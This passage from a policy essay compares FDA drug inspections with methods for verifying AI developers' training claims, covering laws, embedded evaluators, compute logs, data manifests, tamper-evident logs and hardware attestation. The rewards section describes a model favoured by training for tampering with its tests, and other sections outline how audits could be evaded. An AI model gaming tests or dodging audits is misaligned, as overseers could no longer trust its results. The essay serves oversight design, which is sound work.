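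Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. According to Goyal and colleagues, the definition is so narrow that the Hugging Face breach did not qualify. The state can seek up to $1 million per violation, including for false statements. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers, which could matter a great deal because insiders have often exposed drug frauds.

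New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours, and it sets up an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Neither law gives officials a routine right to enter a developer's offices and read its training records. A state attorney general who suspects a violation can demand documents, a power somewhat like an FDA for-cause inspection, but without a site visit. An official with no grounds for suspicion mostly has to rely on what the company publishes.

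#### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation that describes the training process, the data and the computing power used. Open-source models are partly exempt. Under Article 91, the European Commission can demand this documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance.

Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can do this if the developer's documents are not enough, or to investigate serious risks across the EU. It can require access to the model, including its source code, through an online interface or other technical means. If a developer refuses or supplies misleading information, the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

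The Commission's enforcement powers over these models took effect on August 2, 2026. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission inspect models and code, but not buildings. The Commission can ask for training logs under Article 91, but the developer has time to choose and prepare what it sends. Drug companies have the same advantage when the FDA requests records instead of visiting.

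| Arrangement | Right of entry | Duty to keep records | Penalty for refusal | Published findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA, drug plants | Yes | Detailed record of every batch | Refusal is an offense and makes the drugs adulterated | Warning letters; some Form 483s |
| California and New York | No routine right | Unredacted versions of published safety documents | Fines for failing to publish or report | Mainly the developer's own reports |
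| EU AI Act, Articles 91 and 92 | Access to models and code, not premises | Technical documentation, including on training | Large fines | No general duty to publish |
| Voluntary agreements | By invitation | Whatever the developer keeps | None in law; evaluators can often disclose a refusal | Evaluator's report, often after redaction |

#### Proposals in Congress

Three proposals in the US Congress would go beyond the state laws, but none had passed by early December 2026. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July, would require audits of leading AI companies, according to Goyal and colleagues. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that the MONITOR Act would require government approval before a developer releases an advanced model. That would give officials the kind of leverage the FDA has in pre-approval inspections.

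The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Companies would find it harder to prepare for them than for a visiting inspector, and the evaluators could see decisions as staff made them. But evaluators can read only the records that exist, so such a law would work much better if it also required companies to keep training records and penalized them for hiding those records.

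### Secrecy and publication

Developers worry that outsiders will reveal how they train their models. Anthropic says it cannot publish commercially sensitive material, such as compute and training information, and some safety information could help malicious actors. Gomez and colleagues describe a trade-off in which better access to technical information makes audits more reliable but increases the security risk.

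To reduce the danger, Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors work on site or on monitored company devices, and that only part of the team see the most sensitive material, under strict nondisclosure agreements. Companies already use isolated "clean rooms" to examine each other's secrets before a merger. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried secure hardware that lets an evaluator run tests without either side seeing the other's confidential material, though only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

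Other safeguards could weaken the evaluation. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that negotiators discussed having company employees observe the evaluators. An employee may be less candid with a colleague in the room, just as a machine operator may be when her manager interprets for the FDA. The negotiators also discussed barring evaluators from working at two developers at once, which would protect secrets but make it harder to compare companies.

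The terms on interviews are also restrictive. According to Apollo's statement, which Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo cannot publish what it learns from OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. At Wockhardt, employees contradicted a manager, who then admitted lying. An evaluator under Apollo's terms could follow up such a contradiction, but might be unable to publish it if the company declined to confirm the employees' account and no record survived.

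The sharpest dispute is over who controls the final report. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control," and OpenAI promised "editorial independence." But in October Reuters, citing two people familiar with the talks, reported that both companies had sought significant control over publication.

In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material. This is useful, but readers still have to trust METR's judgment about evidence they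 cannot see.

OpenAI's agreement with Transluce lets OpenAI request redactions and prevents Transluce from publishing results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. The complete findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee can act on them, but it is part of the organization being examined, so the arrangement is more like reporting to a drug company's directors than reporting to the FDA.

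AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks companies to let evaluators publish their findings and evidence after a time-limited redaction process that protects only specified interests, such as intellectual property and security. It also asks that evaluators have the same access as highly privileged employees, be protected from retaliation and receive no payment that depends on their findings. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for its pilot. Goodfire's independence is less clear. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down.

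OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). This delay is reasonable for a security flaw that attackers could use, but much harder to justify for a false training claim, because customers and officials would keep relying on the claim in the meantime.

The FDA also blacks out trade secrets, but its inspectors have usually read them first, and the agency decides what to publish and whether to act. Protecting secrets is therefore a better reason to limit what the public sees than what an inspector sees. If a developer refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors draw an adverse conclusion, as financial auditors can. This is a much weaker sanction than the FDA's power to declare a company's drugs adulterated, but auditors could write it into their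 contracts now.

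## Applying inspection methods to claims about AI training

To train a large language model, a developer writes code, assembles data and reserves thousands of specialized chips. In the first stage, pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next piece of a text, and software adjusts the weights to improve the predictions. In the second, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. A run may take months, and it leaves checkpoints, code versions, test results and more specialized records. A scheduler, which assigns jobs to chips, logs which chips the run used and when. A configuration file holds the settings, and a manifest lists the data files. Reinforcement learning also leaves a record of the scored attempts.

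An inspector could check these records for factual and contextual integrity, as FDA inspectors do with an application's data. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) similarly proposes separate checks that a developer's declared uses of AI chips were as described and that it had no undeclared uses. That paper is about agreements between states, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) points out that such methods could also help governments regulate companies.

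| Claim | Records that could settle it | Drug-plant counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used | Scheduler logs, power readings, bills for rented chips | Reconciling ingredients with batches |
| Data included or excluded | Manifest, log of the files the training software read | Tracing deliveries from the warehouse to batches |
| What the developer rewarded | Reward code and its history, scored attempts | Comparing written procedures with what workers do |
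| Evaluations run and reported | Log of every evaluation, including abandoned ones | Looking for unreported laboratory tests |
| Tested model is the released one | Digital fingerprints of both, with their settings | Comparing reserve samples with the product in a study |

Researchers have proposed ways to check computing power, data and a model's identity. The comparisons with drug plants are inferences, and so are most details of the checks on rewards and evaluations.

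### Computing power

Suppose a developer claims to have trained a model on 20,000 chips in 90 days. Each chip can perform at most 10^15 operations a second, but it spends much of its time waiting for data or for other chips, so it achieves only 40 percent of that. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds, and the total is:

20,000 × 10^15 × 0.40 × 7,776,000 ≈ 6.2 × 10^25 operations

This is well below the 10^26 operations at which California's SB 53 begins to apply. But if inspectors find that the scheduler assigned 40,000 chips to the job, and the other figures are right, the true total is about 1.2 × 10^26, which is over the threshold.

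A developer could also run half the chips outside the scheduler, so inspectors would want power readings. If each chip and its share of the cooling draw 1.5 kilowatts, 20,000 chips need 30 megawatts and 40,000 need 60. The electricity company has its own copy of the readings, just as a supplier of active ingredient has its own delivery records.

High power use doesn't prove that the developer trained a bigger model, because the other 20,000 chips might have been answering customers' questions. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, and that no published study measures how often they would raise false alarms. Inspectors would need the scheduler log to see what the power was used for, and the meter to check whether the log is complete.

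The developer can also understate the total without giving a false number. It might count only pretraining, or leave out the training of a larger model whose answers it used to teach this one. Ansari lists teaching a model this way, called distillation, as a loophole in legal thresholds based on computing power. An inspector should therefore establish what the figure covers before checking the arithmetic.

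Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe a log that would make such checks much easier. For each research job, the developer would record the owner, chip type, hours used, code, data, and any other jobs it started. An outside auditor would verify the developer's published totals. The log is meant to show how a developer divides its computing power between making models more capable and other work, but an auditor could also use it to add up everything that went into one model.

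One weakness that worries Dean and Larsen is that developers could use computing power outside the log. A developer that secretly rents chips from another company is much like a drug maker with a shadow factory. Dean and Larsen estimate that, with extra safeguards, the published totals could be off by about 6 percent even if companies had strong reasons to cheat.

A large company could still hide several training runs in six percent of its computing power. The 20,000-chip example uses 43.2 million chip-hours, which would cost $108 million at $2.50 each. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Six percent of that is nearly $600 million, enough for five more runs of this size. Company-wide totals are therefore a poor check on a claim about a single model,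 and auditors would need records of individual jobs.

#### Anthropic's figures for Claude

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He also said that Anthropic had used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. Co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders generally overestimated how much computing power the company used, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report.

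Outsiders can't check this because they have no scheduler logs or power readings for any Claude model. The word "most" also leaves open which models exceeded 10^26. In the forum post *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) notes that McCandlish said the figure included reinforcement learning, which rules out one way of understating it. A reply points out that the largest models may still have used more.

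A developer has an incentive to report a low figure if legal duties begin at a threshold. That is less of a concern here because Anthropic has argued since June for lowering the threshold to 10^25, a change McCandlish expects could affect Anthropic more than most other developers. The statement is probably true, but outsiders have to judge it by Anthropic's motives instead of its records.

Anthropic had corrected an outsider's impression before. In early 2025, it told the writer Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. The software developer Simon Willison quotes Mollick's account.

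The company's finances set only a very loose upper limit on its computing power. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports a computing bill of $8.9 billion for the first half of 2026, with less than a third spent on serving customers. The example run would be about 1 percent of that bill, so even doubling its size would be hard to notice in the total.

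Governments are not much better placed than the public to check these claims. Ansari finds that the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on figures that developers report, and that none has an independent technical way to verify them. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to let outside evaluators monitor how the company allocates its computing power. This would help, but the evaluators would also need the job records for each model to check Kaplan's statement.

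### Training data

It is much easier to prove that a developer used a file than that it didn't. Suppose a developer claims that it kept customers' private conversations out of training. An inspector could search the manifest for the folder where the company stores them and find nothing. But the developer might have used another model to rewrite the conversations and then trained on those versions, which have new names and new wording. A summary with the line "we excluded customer conversations" would hide this. Dean and Larsen's log would record whether each conversation feeds into training, even in paraphrased form.

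To find such material, inspectors could start from the conversations, look for every job that read those files, and see where its output went. FDA inspectors do something similar when they pick a delivery from the warehouse and ask which batches used it. Starting from the manifest would work less well, because a dishonest developer would leave the rewritten files off it or describe them as something else.

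Inspectors can also check whether the quantities match. Models process text in fragments called tokens. If the manifest lists 14 trillion tokens but the training log shows that the model processed 15 trillion, the developer may have used some files twice. Otherwise, a trillion tokens came from files that are not on the manifest.

Training data are easier to check in full than tablets, because software can search the whole set for a given sentence. The search is less reliable for translations and paraphrases, so people would still have to read a sample of the results.

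The developer could record a hash of each file so that later changes can be detected. A hash is a short code that software computes from a file's contents, and altering even one character produces a different code. An auditor can keep the hashes without seeing the data and later check that the developer has handed over the same files. Matching hashes show that nobody has changed the files since the hashes were recorded, but not that the developer trained on them.

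### Rewards

A developer may describe its reinforcement learning accurately and still mislead people about what the model learned. Suppose it trains a model to write software, giving 1 point for code that passes a set of tests and deducting 0.2 points if the model tampers with the tests. A model that honestly fails gets 0, while one that cheats and passes gets 0.8. The developer can truthfully say that it penalized cheating, although its training favored cheating over honest failure.

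To find this, an inspector would need the reward code, which contains the scoring rule, and a sample of scored attempts to see how the rule worked in practice. If human raters or another model gave some of the scores, the inspector would also need their instructions. A written policy might tell raters to mark down unsupported claims, but if 150 of 200 sampled answers with unsupported claims got top marks, the raters were not following the policy. An FDA inspector similarly watches workers at a tablet press to check whether they follow the written procedure.

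The history of the code also matters because developers may change rewards during a run. Like the unassessed repair at the imagined tablet plant, a small change could have effects that nobody checked. An inspector could list every change to the reward code, ask the engineers why they made it, and compare the model's behavior in checkpoints from before and after each change.

Records of pretraining alone would leave out much of this. Radar Digital reports that three successive models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, had nearly identical pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Kaplan used these figures to show how much reinforcement learning can add. The METR team examining OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run should see some of the relevant evidence.

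### Evaluations

Laboratories can test a bad batch until it passes, and AI developers can do the same with an evaluation. Suppose a developer promises not to release a model that scores 50 or more on a test of dangerous knowledge. The model's true average is 52, but the score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 3 points. A single run would come out below 50 about 25 percent of the time. If the developer runs the test five times and reports the lowest score, the chance rises to about 77 percent. (This assumes that the runs are independent and that scores follow a bell curve.)

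The reported score would be real and its file would contain nothing false, so an inspector would have to compare the number of runs in the evaluation system with the number in the report. The system's log should show which checkpoint the developer tested, with what instructions and settings, and whether anyone stopped a run early. Staff can also run tests outside the official system, much as workers at Wockhardt used unofficial forms, so the inspector should check the scheduler log for evaluation jobs.

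Developers often have good reasons to discard a run, such as a software fault that cut off the model's answers. The FDA's rule for setting aside failed laboratory tests would also work well for deciding when to discard runs.

Brundage and colleagues note that public information rarely shows whether a company softened or withheld negative findings. Private access helps only if it includes the original results. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* describes an Anthropic risk report that relied substantially on evidence the public could not see, including internal evaluations. METR received, among other material, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. Written answers can clear up a lot, but they may omit runs that the person answering forgot or never knew about.

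### The tested model and the released one

An AI developer could make the same kind of switch Bolar made with its generic drug by giving evaluators a cautious version of a model and selling a different one.

Comparing weights is simple in principle. The evaluator records a hash of the weights it tested, and an inspector later computes the hash of the weights on the company's servers. If the hashes match, the weights are identical. If 5 percent of the servers run another version, a random sample of 60 servers has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one that does.

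A mismatch may have an innocent explanation. Developers often compress a model to make it cheaper to run, which changes every hash even if the model behaves almost the same. Even when the hashes match, the product may behave differently from the model that was evaluated, because hidden instructions, safety filters and access to tools all affect behavior, and a company may send easy questions to a smaller model. The inspector would therefore need the full settings from the evaluation as well as the weights.

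The developer could also keep a sealed copy of the tested model and its settings, as a drug plant keeps reserve samples. Inspectors could then send the same questions to the sealed copy and the public service and look for differences larger than chance would explain. Scher and Thiergart propose a stronger version, in which secure hardware confirms that the evaluated code and weights are the ones in use.

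The comparison needs to be repeated after release because developers keep updating their models. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks, and want findings to expire when the assumptions behind them no longer hold.

### Logs that reveal tampering

All of these checks depend on records the developer controls. A tamper-evident log reduces the problem by making later changes visible. Each entry includes a hash of the entry before it, so altering the 500th entry changes the hash that belongs in the 501st and every hash after that. Every evening, the developer sends the latest hash to an outside auditor. If someone later rewrites the entries up to that point, the log's hash for that evening will no longer match the auditor's copy.

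The auditor can't learn a record's contents from its hash, so the developer gives away no secrets. Common software for managing code already links its records by hashes, and developers could probably adopt the method for training records within months. At Intas's Dehradun plant, a hash held outside the company would have shown that someone had changed the batch records.

A tamper-evident log can't stop someone from entering false information, and it can't record a job that bypasses it. The log would be most useful if the scheduler and training software made entries automatically, and if the developer had to start the log before the training run.

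### Rerunning part of the training

A laboratory can retest a reserve sample of tablets cheaply, but repeating the example training run would take 20,000 chips another 90 days and cost another $108 million. An auditor could instead repeat short stretches of the run. Baker and colleagues describe this approach, which builds on earlier "proof-of-learning" research.

Suppose the developer saves a checkpoint every 2.4 hours, dividing the run into 900 intervals. It first gives the auditor a hash of every checkpoint, so that it can't adjust the checkpoints later. The auditor then picks some intervals at random. For each interval, the auditor loads the starting checkpoint, runs the declared code on the declared data, and compares the result with the ending checkpoint. If the two are close enough, the developer probably used the declared code and data for that interval.

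Rerunning 60 of the 900 intervals would take six days on the same number of chips and cost about $7.2 million. If 5 percent of the intervals were false, the auditor would have about a 95 percent chance of picking at least one. But a developer might need to use forbidden data in only five intervals, and the chance of picking at least one of those is about 29 percent. The auditor should therefore also choose some intervals deliberately, such as those just after a change to the data or the reward code.

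The comparison has to allow for small differences, because chips may not perform their arithmetic in the same order each time. Baker and colleagues warn that a developer might be able to use this allowance to fake results it never computed, and that auditors would need further tests to catch this. Reinforcement learning is probably harder to repeat than pretraining, because the model's attempts involve chance and sometimes outside tools.

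The auditor also needs chips that both sides trust to protect the developer's code and data without letting the developer control the test. Scher and Thiergart call such shared infrastructure "a tall order" between countries. It should be easier for a company and an auditor under contract, who could start by rerunning a few intervals on the developer's own chips under supervision. This would be weaker evidence, but it would show whether the records are complete enough for someone to repeat any of the training.

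Ansari classifies proof of training as still requiring research. Even a perfect version could confirm the training run that the developer declared but couldn't rule out an undeclared one.

### Hardware attestation

Hardware attestation would let auditors get some of their evidence from the chips themselves. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip. When the chip starts, it checks its basic software and uses the key to sign a report of what it loaded. An auditor can verify the signature without learning the key. More ambitious designs would also report the number of operations, hashes of the data, and the training techniques. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could allow outside checks without exposing the developer's secrets.

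A balance's time-stamped printout is better evidence than an analyst's handwritten note because a machine makes the record. A chip's attestation of the code it ran is better evidence than a developer's own account for much the same reason. But the analyst can still weigh the wrong sample, and the developer can still describe the code dishonestly.

Some of the technology exists. NVIDIA's H100 chip has a built-in key and can produce signed reports. But large training runs use thousands of chips, and Ansari reported in April 2026 that the secure mode on current chips did not support jobs spread over several chips, though NVIDIA had suggested that its next generation would. Ansari also cites an estimate that chips that meter their own operations would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take four more years before enough of them were in use.

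Security is also a problem because the developer owns the chips and has plenty of time to attack them. Baker and colleagues cite a graduate student who used a laptop to break a certified Intel security component in 2020, and Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies of this kind. Hardware flaws usually can't be repaired after manufacture, and replacing 4 million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

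They therefore suggest separate devices, such as power sensors or monitors on the cables between chips. Auditors could add these to existing data centers and design them with security as the priority. The strongest versions would still require changes to the equipment around the chips.

| Method | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Billing records and power meters | Usable now | Incomplete, and too coarse to identify a model |
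| Visits and interviews | Usable now | Take many hours of skilled work |
| Tamper-evident logs | Probably usable within months | Do not stop false entries |
| Partial reruns | Small trials possible; reliable use needs research | Miss undeclared runs |
| Hardware attestation | Partly available on single chips; large runs need research | Developers may break the security |

The ratings for logs and small trials are inferences. The others mostly follow Ansari, who thinks inspectors can visit data centers without new technology. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often substitute for methods that are not ready. For example, inspectors can count the chips in a building now, without waiting for chips that report their own location.

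### Where the comparison with drug plants fails

Drug inspections work partly because CGMP requires detailed records. If a tablet plant can't show inspectors a batch record, the FDA can cite the plant without proving that anything else went wrong. AI developers have no equally detailed duty to keep records, so a developer that deleted its scheduler logs might have broken no rule. This is probably the most serious weakness in the comparison, because none of the checks can work on records that no longer exist.

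Legislators could fix this without telling developers how to train models. A short rule could require developers to keep the records for the five kinds of claims until some time after the model leaves the market. Storage would not be a major obstacle. If each of the 900 checkpoints takes 14 terabytes and storage costs $20 per terabyte a month, keeping them all would cost about $3 million a year, less than 3 percent of the cost of the run. Keeping only every tenth checkpoint would reduce that to about $300,000 a year but make each rerun ten times longer.

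Ansari describes a proposal for production controls at AI chip factories, modeled on good manufacturing practice for drugs. Extending the idea to training records is an inference. Until there is such a law, Dean and Larsen suggest that companies disclose information about their computing power in the safety frameworks they publish under SB 53, and later in financial filings, where false statements would carry real liability.

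Digital records also make both inspection and forgery easier than paper records do. An inspector can copy millions of log entries and search them from another country, but an administrator can also alter them from another country. Workers at Ranbaxy's Toansa plant had to backdate forms one at a time, while a program could produce thousands of consistent false entries in minutes. FDA inspectors benefit from how much work a convincing forgery takes, an advantage that inspectors of AI developers would have less of. Hashes held outside the company are therefore more important, as are records kept by others, such as electricity companies and chip rental firms.

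Visits would still be worthwhile because an inspector in the building can notice a room of chips that is missing from the inventory or ask an engineer about a folder with an odd name. Baker and colleagues consider interviews and whistleblower programs among the methods that need the least preparation, although it is unclear how well these methods would work against a determined conspiracy.

AI developers have a stronger case for secrecy than most drug companies. A tablet maker has already described its process to the FDA, and a competitor would still need a plant and approval to copy it. A training method may fit in a few files that a rival with enough chips could use immediately.

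Many training claims can be checked without publishing the method. An auditor checking whether a model was trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, for example, has to publish only "yes" or "no." Auditors could read secrets on site, and Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI systems could analyze material too sensitive to share directly. That may become practical, but auditors would have to verify the AI system and make sure that the developer had not chosen which material it analyzed.

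Some secrets limit what readers can conclude. After Anthropic's redactions, METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers can't choose between those interpretations without seeing the evidence. For claims that depend on such evidence, a second team with the same access would add more confidence than a longer public report.

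The small number of leading developers makes inspection much easier. Monthly visits to ten developers would total 120 a year, far fewer than the FDA makes to drug plants. Inspectors could follow a training run from start to finish instead of reconstructing it afterwards, and a developer would find it hard to prepare a special set of records for each visit.

However, evaluators who spend months inside one company might stop noticing problems, as inspectors who kept returning to the same medical device plants may have done. They might also come to depend on the company's goodwill. Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several organizations, which should help if they check the same claims separately and Anthropic replaces some of them regularly.

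The number of developers may not stay small either. If Anthropic is right that frontier models now need fewer than 10^26 operations, a threshold of 10^25 makes more sense. At the speeds in the example, about 3,200 chips could reach that threshold in 90 days. Many more companies can afford 3,200 chips than 40,000, and their training would be harder to spot from power use. Inspectors would then have to choose which developers to visit, as the FDA does with drug plants.
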